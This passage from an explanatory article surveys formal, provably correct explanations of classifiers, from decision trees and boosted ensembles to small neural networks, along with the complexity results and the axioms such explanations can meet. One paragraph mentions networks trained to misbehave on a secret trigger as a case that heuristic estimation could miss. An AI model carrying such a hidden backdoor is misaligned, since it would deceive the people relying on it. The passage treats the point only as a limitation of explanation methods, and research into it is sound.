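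Cooper and Amgoud address this by comparing how many possible inputs each explanation covers. "Not pregnant" covers all men and most women, while "man" covers only the men, so they keep the first and discard the second. In general, they discard a sufficient set if another one covers all the same inputs and more. In the example with 21 features, only the last feature remains.

This requires more computation. For an arbitrary known classifier, checking that a set is sufficient is coNP-complete, but checking that no other set has wider coverage is Π₂ᵖ-complete, the same level of the polynomial hierarchy as the Σ₂ᵖ problems from earlier. For a decision tree, dropping the coverage test avoids most of this computation. Marques-Silva notes that finding one irreducible explanation for a tree still takes polynomial time if the constraints are simple if-then rules.

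Contrastive explanations tend to get longer under constraints, because the changed input has to be possible. If a model predicts class 1 for women and the patient is a pregnant woman, changing only her sex would produce a pregnant man, so the contrastive explanation has to include both sex and pregnancy. This makes advice about changes more realistic. The duality between contrastive and abductive explanations still holds, so "pregnant" is now an abductive explanation by itself.

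### Constraints learned from data

The rule about pregnancy is common knowledge, but most constraints on real data are unknown. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) uses existing rule-learning programs to extract them from a dataset. According to Marques-Silva, the paper's experiments produced shorter abductive explanations and longer contrastive ones, as the theory predicts.

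The new risk is that a rule can hold throughout a dataset and still be false. If a hospital has no record of a patient on both drugs, the program may conclude that the combination is impossible. If the guidelines then change and a patient takes both, the explanation "drug A guarantees class 1" is wrong for that patient, because it was validly derived from a false premise. Such errors especially affect unusual people, because the data contained nobody like them.

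Yu and colleagues partly address this by reporting which rules each explanation used, so that anyone who doubts the explanation can examine them. A pharmacist would quickly recognise a false rule about two drugs, but would find it much harder to judge a rule that links five laboratory values and has no obvious medical meaning.

Cooper and Amgoud also study the most extreme version, in which the program assumes that nothing outside the dataset can occur. The program needs only the model's predictions on the dataset, and the time to find an irreducible explanation grows only in proportion to the number of cases and the square of the number of features. But the explanation may fail on a new case. Their example is a classifier that gives class 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1, or when x3 and x4 are both 1. In a sample of six cases, x2 is 1 whenever x1 is, so x1=1 becomes an explanation of the prediction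 for (1, 1, 1, 1). The input (1, 0, 0, 0) also has x1=1, but it gets class 0.

Explanations based on a sample can contradict each other. A program might explain that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so one explanation implies that it is a mammal and the other that it is not. This cannot happen with explanations that hold for every possible input, because the program would have to assign two classes to any animal that matched both.

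### Explanations that hold most of the time

Instead of ruling out unlikely inputs, one can tolerate a few failures. A *probabilistic explanation* is a set S that preserves the prediction with at least a stated probability δ:

Pr( κ(x) = c | xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S ) ≥ δ.

When δ = 1 and every input has a nonzero probability, this is the definition of a sufficient set. Anchors estimates the same probability by sampling, but for a decision tree a program can calculate it exactly.

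Suppose we fix only x5=1 (X holds the top-right corner) in the earlier board (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) and treat all boards as equally likely. The program counts how many of the 16 remaining boards follow each path.

| Path | Class | Boards with x5=1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1=1 | 1 | 8 |
| x1=0, x2=1, x4=1 | 1 | 2 |
| x1=0, x2=1, x4=0, x5=1 | 1 | 2 |
| x1=0, x2=0, x3=1, x4=1 | 1 | 1 |
| x1=0, x2=0, x3=1, x4=0, x5=1 | 1 | 1 |
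| x1=0, x2=0, x3=0 | 0 | 2 |
| the two paths with x5=0 | 0 | 0 |

The class stays at 1 on 14 of the 16 boards, or 87.5%. If we accept δ = 0.85, the explanation needs one feature instead of two. It is irreducible, because only 78% of boards get class 1 when no feature is fixed.

The two failures are the only boards where X has none of the centre, top left or bottom right, so the explanation is wrong for that whole group. Similarly, a guarantee that holds for 95% of loan applicants might fail for everyone in some small group.

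### Why deletion stops working

The deletion algorithm depends on the fact that fixing more features can never make a sufficient set insufficient. However, fixing more features can lower the probability of a class. On the board where X holds all four corners but not the centre, fixing x1=0 and x2=1 gives class 1 with probability 75%. Fixing only x2=1 raises the probability to 87.5%, because the centre may then hold an X, which guarantees class 1.

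One pass of deletion can therefore leave unnecessary features. Here is a pass on the same board with δ = 0.8 that tries to delete the corners first and the centre last.

| Feature tried | Features still fixed | Probability of class 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | {1, 3, 4, 5} | 100% | 2 stays free |
| 3 | {1, 4, 5} | 75% | 3 goes back |
| 4 | {1, 3, 5} | 100% | 4 stays free |
| 5 | {1, 3} | 75% | 5 goes back |
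| 1 | {3, 5} | 100% | 1 stays free |

The algorithm returns {3, 5}, although {3} alone reaches 87.5%. It put features 3 and 5 back because the empty centre was still fixed, which lowered the probability.

A second pass would repair this example, but repeated passes don't always suffice. Suppose two features have three possible values each, and the model gives class 1 when both features have the value "a" or when neither does. For the instance (a, a), fixing both features gives 100%, fixing one gives 33%, and fixing none gives 56%. With δ = 0.5, the algorithm can't remove either feature alone, but it could remove both together. To confirm that a set is irreducible, a program may have to examine very many of its subsets.

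The complexity results reflect this difficulty. According to Bassan and colleagues, Wäldchen and co-authors first studied the problem in 2021. For classifiers given as logical circuits, deciding whether a probabilistic explanation with at most k features exists is complete for the class NP^PP. Such a problem requires searching for a solution, as in NP, but even checking a candidate requires counting an enormous number of cases. In 2022, Arenas and co-authors proved that even finding an irreducible probabilistic explanation is NP-hard for decision trees, so trees lose much of their computational advantage when the guarantee is only probabilistic.

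Izza and co-authors get around this by accepting sets that are only approximately irreducible. For trees, they calculate each probability by counting along the paths, as above. For naive Bayes classifiers, they use dynamic programming, which builds the answer from stored partial results. Marques-Silva describes these methods as efficient in practice, and one of them is the method that halved the average length of explanations for spam emails. The stated probability is still exact under the assumed distribution, but the user loses the assurance that no feature is redundant, and redundancy was the original complaint about tree paths.

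### Which inputs count as likely

Every probability in such an explanation depends on an assumption about how often different inputs occur. If X holds each square with probability one half, x5=1 gives class 1 in 87.5% of cases. If X holds each square with probability one fifth, the figure for the same tree drops to 49%. The abductive explanation x3=1 and x5=1 gives class 1 in 100% of cases under both assumptions.

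Researchers usually assume that features are independent, often with all values equally likely, or they use the frequencies in a dataset. Independence makes the counting easy, but it gives weight to combinations that don't exist, such as pregnant men. Dataset frequencies preserve the dependencies between features. But if the explanation fixes a few exact numbers, the person whose prediction is being explained may be the only one in the data who matches them, which makes the probability trivially 100%.

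The distribution should match the cases to which people will apply the explanation, and anyone who quotes a percentage should say which distribution produced it. For a doctor with ordinary patients, recent records approximate that distribution reasonably well until the patient population changes. Past records are a poor basis for guarantees when people can choose their inputs. If one loan application in a thousand would exploit a gap in the model, applicants who learn of the gap will make that application much more common. Security questions like this need a guarantee that holds without exception under constraints that somebody has checked.

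### Ranges instead of single values

Exact values are a problem for ordinary abductive explanations as well, and inflated explanations avoid it. Each chosen feature gets a set of allowed values Eᵢ that contains the instance's own value, and the guarantee becomes

∀x: [xᵢ ∈ Eᵢ for all i ∈ S] → κ(x) = c.

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) contains a small tree that gives each person a score. As an example, we can treat this tree as a complete model that predicts class 1 when the score is at least 0.

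| Age | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| under 25 | any | −2 |
| 25 to 29 | any | 3 |
| 30 or over | under 50,000 | 1 |
| 30 or over | 50,000 or more | −1 |

For a 27-year-old who earns 40,000, the abductive explanation is the age alone, which taken literally covers only 27-year-olds. A program can widen this to "aged 25 to 29" by moving each end of the range to the next threshold in the tree and checking for a counterexample. This takes only a few checks because the tree treats all ages between two thresholds alike.

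If the program widens the age range before it tries to drop income, it reaches a different rule, "aged 25 or over and earning under 50,000". This rule uses one more feature but has no upper age limit. Dropping a feature means widening its range to all possible values, so the order of the steps matters here just as it does in deletion.

Ranges also show how much a person's features can change without changing the prediction. A 35-year-old who earns 40,000 would get the same prediction with any income below 50,000. The ranges that Izza and colleagues take from the tree path can be narrower than necessary. For example, the 35-year-old's path requires an age of at least 30, but a minimum of 25 would be enough to guarantee the same prediction.

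### How confident the model is

The two rules for the 27-year-old guarantee the same class but cover different levels of confidence. Everyone aged 25 to 29 scores 3, while the wider rule also covers people who score 1, which is much closer to the point where the class changes. The usual formula for turning a score s into a confidence between 0 and 1 is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which gives 95% for a score of 3 and 73% for a score of 1. An abductive explanation guarantees only the class, so it can cover cases in which the model's confidence is barely above 50%.

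In a June 2026 paper, Chagas and colleagues measure the problem with what they call the *minimum confidence threshold*. For an explanation of class 1, this is the lowest score among all inputs that match the explanation. For the other class, whose scores are negative, it is the highest. They compute it for boosted trees, whose score is the sum of the outputs of many trees, using a solver to search for the matching input with the worst score.

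A user can then set a minimum score τ. The program runs the deletion algorithm as usual but removes a feature only if the worst score stays at or above τ. With τ = 0, this gives an ordinary abductive explanation. One pass is enough because fixing another feature never adds matching inputs, so the worst score can't fall, whereas the probability in a probabilistic explanation can.

The researchers trained boosted trees on four public datasets and explained 100 predictions for each class. The table gives averages for class 1. The stricter explanations had to guarantee at least 75% of the instance's own score.

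| Dataset | Features in the data | Confidence in the prediction | Guaranteed by ordinary explanation | Its length | Guaranteed by stricter explanation | Its length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10 | 84% | 59% | 3.5 | 81% | 5.3 |
| Adult | 14 | 87% | 58% | 4.9 | 84% | 6.7 |
| Mushroom | 22 | 99% | 62% | 3.3 | 99% | 8.0 |
| Spambase | 57 | 92% | 52% | 13.3 | 89% | 19.1 |

On the spam data, the model was 92% confident on average, but the explanations guaranteed hardly more than 50%. The results for the other class were similar, except that ordinary explanations on the mushroom data already guaranteed 83%.

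Chagas and colleagues call the extra length modest because they compare it with the number of features in the dataset. On the spam data, six more features are about 10% of the 57 available. But a reader sees only the explanation, and the explanations grew by between 38% and 143%. Asking for a weaker guarantee adds fewer features. For one person in the Adult census data, the model was 98% confident, and an ordinary explanation with five features guaranteed only 51%. Requiring half the original score produced an explanation with six features that guaranteed 89%. This second explanation left out age and occupation, which the first had included. For between 1% and 34% of predictions, depending on the dataset and class, the program found a stronger guarantee without adding any features.

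These guarantees have the same problems described earlier in this section. The explanations in the paper fix single values, such as exactly 40 working hours a week, and the worst score may belong to an input that could never occur. Ranges and domain constraints could be added to the same method. A high score is also not evidence that the model is right. Checking whether predictions with 89% confidence are correct 89% of the time requires data, so a solver cannot do it from the model alone.

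### Truth, fairness and causes

A formal explanation can be correct even when the model is bad. Marques-Silva reports that in the meningitis tree from the beginning, being over five years old and living in a rural area is enough for a diagnosis of the disease. This explanation is proved correct for the model but makes no medical sense. It is useful because a doctor who reads those two conditions will see at once that the model needs fixing. With less familiar features, a reader could easily mistake the proof of the explanation for evidence that the diagnosis is right.

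Formal explanations can establish somewhat more about fairness. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, call a decision biased if it is based on protected features, such as sex, and a classifier biased if it can make such decisions. They note that the reasons behind an unbiased decision can sometimes prove that the classifier is biased. For example, the three-rule list for predicting arrests gives "no arrest" for the 22-year-old woman from the earlier example. This decision is unbiased, because a man of the same age and record would get the same prediction. But one of her abductive explanations consists of her offences and her sex. Abductive explanations contain no redundant features, so there must be two people who differ only in sex and get different predictions. The list does predict arrest for a 19-year-old man with one prior offence but not for a 19-year-old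 woman with the same record.

The absence of sex from every explanation would prove much less. A model can disadvantage women without using sex, through a correlated feature such as part-time work. Domain constraints can also hide direct use of sex. If a model uses only sex, "pregnant" is a valid explanation of its prediction for a pregnant woman, though it contains no protected feature. Anyone who checks for bias should therefore run the test without constraints, or at least with Cooper and Amgoud's preference for wider coverage, which would give "woman" as the explanation.

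A guarantee about the model also doesn't establish what causes what. Moving from a village to a city may change the meningitis tree's prediction, but it won't cure the disease. The same problem arises when people try to act on a contrastive explanation, which assumes that all other features stay the same. A loan applicant might raise their income by changing jobs, but the new job would reset the length of current employment, which the model also uses. Predicting the result requires knowing how the features affect each other in the world, and the model doesn't contain that information.

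## Formal explanations of tree ensembles and neural networks

Rudin recommends simple models partly because a separate explanation of a black box may be wrong. A proved explanation can't be wrong about the model, so formal methods seem to remove that reason. If software can prove a short explanation for every prediction of an accurate but complicated model, a bank has less to gain from restricting itself to a small tree. How much less depends on which models the software can handle and on how long and how general the explanations are.

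### Turning a deletion step into a solver query

Each step of the deletion algorithm requires a search for a counterexample. For a single tree, a program only has to go through the leaves, but for a more complicated model it writes the search as a set of constraints:

xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i that is still fixed, and κ(x) ≠ c.

A solver then either finds values that satisfy all the constraints, which form a counterexample, or proves that none exist. Only the translation of κ into constraints differs between kinds of model.

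Marques-Silva describes how the same queries can find a smallest explanation. For example, on the tic-tac-toe board where X holds all five squares, the program might first guess that no square needs fixing. The solver would return the empty board, which differs on every square, so the explanation must contain at least one of the five. If the next guess is {3}, the solver can return the board where X holds only the bottom-right corner, so the explanation must also contain one of the other four squares. The guess {1} meets both requirements, and the solver finds no counterexample. No smaller set meets them, so {1} is a smallest explanation. This process may take a great many rounds on a large model.

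The guarantee now depends on the solver, a complicated program that could have bugs. Iser points out that when modern solvers for logical satisfiability find no solution, they can write out a proof, which formally verified software can check. This check would not catch a mistake in translating the model into constraints.

### Tree ensembles

Ignatiev and colleagues translate an ensemble of boosted trees into constraints on yes/no variables. They split each numerical feature into intervals at the thresholds that the trees use. The variables record which interval each feature falls in and which leaf each tree reaches, and the constraints link the intervals to the leaves. The solver then looks for the combination of leaves that most favours another class.

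A made-up ensemble for loan applications shows why the constraints matter. It predicts class 1 if the total score is above 0.

| Test | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|
| Income under 40,000 | −2 | 1 |
| Income under 60,000 | 2 | −1 |
| Age under 30 | −1 | 2 |

A 35-year-old applicant who earns 50,000 scores 5. If income is free to vary, the total is 2 below 40,000, 5 between 40,000 and 60,000, and 2 from 60,000 upwards. It is always positive, so the class can't change and income stays free. If age is free as well, a 25-year-old who earns 30,000 scores −1, which changes the class, so age must be fixed again. The explanation is the applicant's age. A program that added up the lowest score from each income tree would have got −3, or −1 with the score for age, and kept income fixed unnecessarily. Those lowest scores require an income that is both under 40,000 and at least 60,000,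 which the constraints exclude.

Real ensembles are much larger, but solvers can still explain them. In 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues explained ensembles with 50 trees per class, which translated into as many as 10,183 variables and 102,611 logical clauses. They found an abductive explanation for each of the 3,755 predictions on a laptop, taking 1.5 seconds on average, with a median of 0.27 seconds. Marques-Silva reported in 2022 that solvers could explain random forests with thousands of nodes, a size he considered typical of practical use.

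For data in tables, an institution therefore no longer needs a simple model just to give correct explanations, but it may still want one to give short explanations. The explanations of the ensembles contained nine features on average, whereas an explanation of a tree limited to six tests per path never needs more than six, because the features tested on the path are already a sufficient set. An explanation of one prediction also applies only to people who match it, so someone who wants to study the model before anyone uses it, as the apartment-price researchers did with theirs, still has good reason to prefer the tree.

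### A small neural network

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple function. The most common choice in this work is the *ReLU*, which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Marques-Silva gives an example with a single neuron and two yes/no features, which predicts class 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is positive. As constraints, the neuron becomes

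x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 = t − s, with t ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0,

t = 0 if z = 1, and s = 0 if z = 0.

Here t is the neuron's output, s is the amount by which the sum falls below 0, and z is a switch that prevents both from being positive. The class is 1 when t > 0.

The instance (1, 0) gives t = 0.5 and class 1. If x₁ is free, the solver can set it to 0, which gives s = 0.5, t = 0 and class 0, so x₁ must stay fixed. If x₂ is free, the sum can only rise to 1.5, so x₂ stays free and the explanation is x₁ = 1.

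A solver represents each ReLU with a binary variable that records whether the unit is active. Once all these variables are fixed, the network is a linear formula and the query is easy, but 24 neurons already allow about 16.8 million combinations. Solvers can rule out most of these without trying them individually, but Marques-Silva wrote in 2022 that exact methods could handle only networks with a few tens of neurons.

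Ignatiev and colleagues used networks of about that size, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and at most 1,121 parameters. On the same datasets as before, which have only 27 features on average, the abductive explanations had a mean length of 19.7 features and a median of 15. The networks were small enough to explain exactly, so approximation did not cause this length. An explanation that repeats most of a person's record is not much better than the record itself, so for these networks a provably correct explanation does little to replace a simple model.

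### Explanations that hold only nearby

An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and a network that classifies images well has far more than 24 neurons. To deal with such networks, researchers usually weaken the guarantee. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, let the free pixels change by at most a chosen amount ε. A set S is then sufficient if

∀x: [xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S, and |xᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ε for all i ∉ S] → κ(x) = c.

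This has the same form as a domain constraint, with a neighbourhood of the image in place of the set of possible inputs. Unlike the inputs a domain constraint excludes, inputs outside the neighbourhood can easily occur.

Without the limit, free pixels could take any value, and changing them could often produce a different digit, so an explanation would have to fix nearly the whole image. Most of the inputs it excluded would be meaningless noise. The limit also makes the solver's work easier, because many ReLUs can't switch between zero and a positive output within a small neighbourhood.

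The drawback of the limit is easy to see on the one-neuron network if its inputs can be any number from 0 to 1. For the instance (0.6, 0.3), the sum exceeds the threshold by 0.4.

| Largest change allowed | Explanations of class 1 |
|---|---|
| under 0.2 | the empty set |
| from 0.2 to just under 0.4 | {1} and {2} |
| 0.4 or more | {1} |

With a distance limit of 0.25, software can prove that x₂=0.3 explains the prediction of class 1. The input (0, 0.3) has the same x₂ but gets class 0. The proof is still correct, because that input lies outside the neighbourhood, but a reader who sees only "x₂=0.3 guarantees class 1" will wrongly believe that this holds for every input.

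These explanations are closely related to *adversarial examples*, slightly altered inputs that a model puts in a different class. Each deletion query checks whether an adversarial example exists that changes only the free pixels, so researchers can reuse the many tools built to verify that networks resist such changes. If an image has no adversarial example in the neighbourhood, its explanation is empty. Wu and colleagues found this for a handwritten 0 when each pixel could change by at most 1%. They suggest choosing a larger ε in such cases, and they colour the pixels by how much change each can tolerate, so that the user can see the effect of the choice of ε.

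I would be cautious about treating the resulting pictures as reasons for a prediction, if "reason" means what causes the network to classify the input as a 0.

The pixels in an explanation are those that have to stay the same to rule out adversarial examples near the input. Some of them can be informative. For a handwritten 2, the explanation includes dark background pixels as well as the white strokes, because turning those background pixels white could make the digit a 0 or a 3.

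The guarantee holds only when every pixel in the explanation keeps its exact value. Wu and colleagues also explain a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway, using pictures from a camera on the wing. With ε at 5%, they suggest that modest changes, such as different brightness in different weather, will not compromise taxiing. The guarantee does not cover this case, because a change in brightness also alters the pixels in the explanation.

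Their comparison with Anchors has a similar problem. They pasted explanations from Anchors over 1,000 other images, and only 37 of 100 explanations for handwritten digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs always kept the prediction. They list their own explanations as 100% robust, but that figure refers to changes of at most 5% for the digits and 0.5% for the signs. Their guarantee doesn't cover replacing the whole background, which is a much harsher test.

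### How far the methods reach

VeriX runs the deletion algorithm one pixel at a time. To keep explanations short, it measures how much the network's confidence depends on each pixel and tries to free the least important pixels first. On MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, explanations averaged 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random order. The ordering is only a rule of thumb. For probabilistic explanations of single predictions, Bassan and colleagues prove that no efficient method can guarantee an explanation within any bounded factor of the smallest size.

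Running times rise steeply with network size. The average times below are for changes of at most 3%, on MNIST and on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images.

| Images | Network | Check | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | small, fully connected | exact | 2.7 minutes |
| MNIST | convolutional | exact | 83 minutes |
| GTSRB | convolutional | exact | 3.6 hours |
| MNIST | 50,960 ReLUs | approximate | 31 minutes |
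| GTSRB | 106,416 ReLUs | approximate | 2.4 hours |

The approximate check calculates bounds on each neuron's output instead of searching through the switches. It never overlooks a counterexample, but it sometimes fails to rule one out where none exists, and the pixel then goes back into the explanation. The guarantee still holds, but the explanation may contain redundant pixels. In a test on MNIST with changes of up to 5%, the average explanation grew from 181 pixels to 331. The formal researchers criticized decision trees for having redundant features in their paths, but the approximate check allows redundant pixels in order to handle a larger network.

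*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) reduces computation time by starting with a simplified version of the network and adding detail only where it needs more precision. Compared with the standard method, this cut the time by 41% on MNIST, 56% on GTSRB and 36% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many pixels at once. Testing each pixel separately is not enough for this. In the one-neuron network with a limit of 0.25, for example, either input can vary alone without changing the class, but varying both can lower the sum by 0.5, which is more than the margin of 0.4. FAME therefore calculates the most that each pixel could reduce the margin. It then frees pixels, starting with those that could reduce it least, for as long as the total reduction stays within the margin for every other class. After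 each round it recalculates the bounds, which often allows it to free more pixels. An exact method can then remove some of the remaining redundancy.

The table compares FAME with VeriX+, a faster successor to VeriX, with changes of at most 5% on MNIST and 1% on GTSRB.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
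| MNIST, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

FAME is faster on all four networks. Its explanations are larger on the fully connected GTSRB network, although Boumazouza and colleagues say they are consistently smaller. The averages leave out every image whose prediction was already robust, since its explanation would be empty. The paper also reports explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of network, trained on CIFAR-10. Boumazouza and colleagues describe these as the first formal explanations for such a complex architecture, and acknowledge that the approximation gets looser as networks get deeper.

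These networks are still much smaller than language models. Developers rarely publish the sizes of their current models, but GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. On a full-length input, the neurons in its feed-forward layers produce about ten billion values, roughly 90,000 times the number of ReLUs in the largest VeriX network, which has 106,416. Computing one explanation for that network took over two hours, even with an approximate check.

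Apart from their size, language models are hard to explain formally because they multiply computed values by one another, which makes the bounds looser. It is also less obvious what counts as a small change to a sentence. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier method for explaining sentiment classifiers, in which each word may change only to one of its closest neighbours in the model's representation. This definition is workable for a yes/no judgement about a short review. But a chatbot's answer consists of hundreds of successive predictions, and a proof that one of them would stay the same would explain very little of the answer.

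### Proofs about what happens inside a network

An abductive explanation depends only on which outputs a network gives for which inputs, not on how the network computes them. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study the computation itself, usually by experiment. Some have tried to turn their findings into proofs.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Jason Gross and co-authors, 2024) proves a minimum accuracy over all inputs for small transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. Running the model on every input is always enough to prove this, but four numbers from 0 to 63 already give about 16.8 million inputs, and each further number multiplies the total by 64. A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the model works, for example that it gives the most attention to the largest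 number.

Gross and co-authors tried 102 proof strategies on 151 models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave better bounds, so proof length could be used to test the quality of an interpretation. The main difficulty was small errors without any pattern. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically around 1, but a proof that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for a sum of 100, which may make the guarantee useless.

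Proofs could also concern *circuits*, the parts of a network that researchers think are responsible for a certain behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling or replacing everything else and comparing the outputs on a sample of inputs. Like the sampling in Anchors, this can miss inputs where the outputs differ. A solver could instead check whether the circuit and the full network ever disagree within a neighbourhood, and the deletion algorithm could remove neurons instead of features. But adding a part to a working circuit can break it. For example, if two neurons cancel each other out, a circuit that works with neither of them may fail with only one. One pass of deletion therefore doesn't guarantee an irreducible circuit, as it does for sets of features, because adding a feature to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient. The solver also has to handle the circuit and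 the network together, so the same size limits apply.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, uses the term "heuristic explanation" for something quite different from the output of LIME or Anchors. It means a formal argument about why a network behaves as it does, built from the network's own structure, that supports an estimate without proving it. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, 2022) sets out the basic idea. Unless someone has pointed out a connection between two quantities X and Y, one assumes that

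E[XY] = E[X] E[Y].

Suppose a model predicts class 1 when "x₂ or x₃" and "x₂ or x₅" both hold. Each condition holds for three quarters of all inputs, so multiplying the two gives a default estimate of 9/16, or 56%, for class 1. Someone may then notice that x₂ appears in both conditions and correct the estimate to 62.5%. Further argument can revise a heuristic explanation in this way, but can't overturn a valid proof.

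ARC settles for less than proof because large networks probably have many real regularities that have no proof short enough to find. The 10,000 small errors are a simple case. Hardly anyone would expect them all to point the same way, but proving that they don't may require checking nearly all of them. A heuristic argument can rest on the assumption that they mostly cancel out until there is evidence to the contrary.

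The assumption is least safe when a connection exists that nobody has found, for instance if someone has trained a network to misbehave whenever its input contains a secret trigger. An abductive explanation that held for all inputs would cover the trigger, but nobody can compute one for a network of that size. Christiano and co-authors list properties that a good method of heuristic estimation should have, and leave open whether any method has them all.

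## What a trustworthy explanation must guarantee

Software can prove that an explanation is correct and still leave the person who receives it with a false idea of what to do next. An invented loan model shows how this happens. The model uses four yes/no features and refuses an application if at least one of these rules applies:

- the applicant earns under 30,000 and started the current job less than a year ago;
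- the applicant earns under 30,000 and lives in a district where many earlier borrowers defaulted;
- the applicant has large debts and started the current job less than a year ago.

Ana has no large debts, but she has a low income, a new job and an address in such a district, so the model refuses her. The refusal has two abductive explanations. One is her low income together with her new job, and the other is her low income together with her district.

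### Five requirements

The most basic requirement is that an explanation be true of the model. If the bank tells Ana that her new job was enough for a refusal, its explanation is false, because the model accepts people with a new job, a good income and no large debts.

An explanation should also contain no redundant features. Suppose the bank tells Ana that it refused her loan because of her income, her new job and her district. These three together guarantee a refusal, but so do her income and new job alone. Ana may wrongly conclude that moving house would get her the loan.

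An explanation should specify the range of cases for which it holds. Suppose the bank's records contain nobody with a new job, a good income and no large debts. A program that uses only those records can report that a new job always leads to refusal. That rule holds for the bank's past applicants but fails for the next applicant who has a new job, a good income and no large debts. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, argue that people can trust an approximation only if they know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. They compare such explanations to Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most engineering but not for GPS satellites. A formal definition always includes a range, but the recipient may never see it, as with the image explanations that hold only for small changes to the pixels.

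Similar people should get similar explanations, but this isn't always possible. Ben is like Ana but lives in another district, so the only correct explanation for him combines income and job. Carla is like Ana but has had her job for years, so the only correct explanation for her combines income and district. Both explanations are correct for Ana. If the program gives each person one explanation, Ana's must differ from Ben's or Carla's, even though Ben and Carla each differ from her in only one fact. It is easier to guarantee that Ana gets the same explanation each time she asks, but a program that draws a new random sample for each request may fail to do even that.

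Finally, the recipient should be able to check the explanation. If the bank names Ana's income and job, it is telling the truth, but she knows only her own result, so she has to trust the bank. One approved applicant with a low income and a new job would refute the explanation. Confirming it is usually much harder, but in this model none of the four risk factors ever improves an applicant's chances. If Ana knows this and can submit a test application, she needs only one, with a low income, a new job, no large debts and an address elsewhere. If the model refuses that application, it must also refuse every other applicant with a low income and a new job, since none of them can have fewer risk factors.

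### Requirements that conflict

Computer scientist Leila Amgoud and her co-authors have studied which requirements a program's explanations can satisfy together. They state each requirement as an *axiom*, a precise property the explanations must have.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, start with explanations of a whole class instead of a single prediction. Their example is a college that admits applicants who pass the entrance exam and also have work experience, good grades or an earlier application. Everyone it admits has passed the exam, so passing is a *core* condition of admission. Rejected applicants need not have anything in common, since one may have failed the exam despite excellent grades and another may have passed it but met none of the other conditions. A program that reports only core conditions therefore has nothing to report about rejections,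 and it can't mention grades when it explains admissions, although grades decide some of them. So allowing only core conditions conflicts both with always giving an informative explanation and with including everything that matters.

Four other axioms can all be satisfied at once. They require that no reason contain an unnecessary condition, that every reason apply to at least one member of the class, that every member have a reason, and that reasons for different classes never apply to the same case. Amgoud and Ben-Naim conclude that only the program that returns every irreducible sufficient set for the class satisfies all four, but this is slightly too strong. In the earlier tree, which returns x2 if x1=0 and x3 if x1=1, the conditions x2=1 and x3=1 together guarantee class 1. Every input that meets them is also covered by another reason, either x1=0 with x2=1 or x1=1 with x3=1, so a program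 could leave that reason out and still satisfy the four axioms.

The college example also contains a familiar mistake, because the paper matches the irreducible reasons for admission with the conditions of three rules. One rule requires passing the exam, having work experience and being a first-time applicant, but the last condition is redundant because the college also admits repeat applicants who passed the exam.

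Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, study programs that can check explanations only on a sample of inputs. In a sample of 101 zoo animals with 16 features, "gives milk" explains why an antelope is a mammal and "has feathers" explains why a crow is a bird, but the two explanations contradict each other for an animal with both features, as in the earlier platypus example. A program can avoid every such contradiction by keeping only explanations that don't conflict with any other valid explanation in the sample, but explaining the antelope then takes 14 of the 16 features.

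The table compares the programs studied. "No contradictions" means that explanations of different classes never fit the same input. Redundancy and omissions are relative to the inputs each program examines.

| What the program returns | Always an explanation | No contradictions | No redundant features | No omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sufficient sets, whole feature space | yes | yes | no | yes |
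| All abductive explanations, whole feature space | yes | yes | yes | no |
| All sufficient sets, sample only | yes | no | no | yes |
| All irreducible sets, sample only | yes | no | yes | no |
| Only sets that clash with no other, sample only | yes | yes | no | no |
| All sufficient sets of a substitute model | yes | yes | no | no |

The substitute model in the last row, such as a decision tree, agrees with the original on the whole sample. For the zoo, if the tree tests for milk first, milk alone can explain the antelope's classification, and the crow's explanation must then include the absence of milk. This is much shorter than 14 features, but the guarantee covers the tree, not the original model. Another tree could agree equally well with the data but test for feathers first, and so classify a feathered animal that gives milk as a bird. Amgoud and colleagues accept that the choice of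 substitute is essentially arbitrary.

The conflict between short and consistent explanations therefore comes from relying on a sample. If software can examine the whole model, abductive explanations are both irreducible and free of contradictions, which is a strong argument for giving the software that access. Even then, irreducibility conflicts with completeness, because a complete set of explanations includes the longer sufficient sets too.

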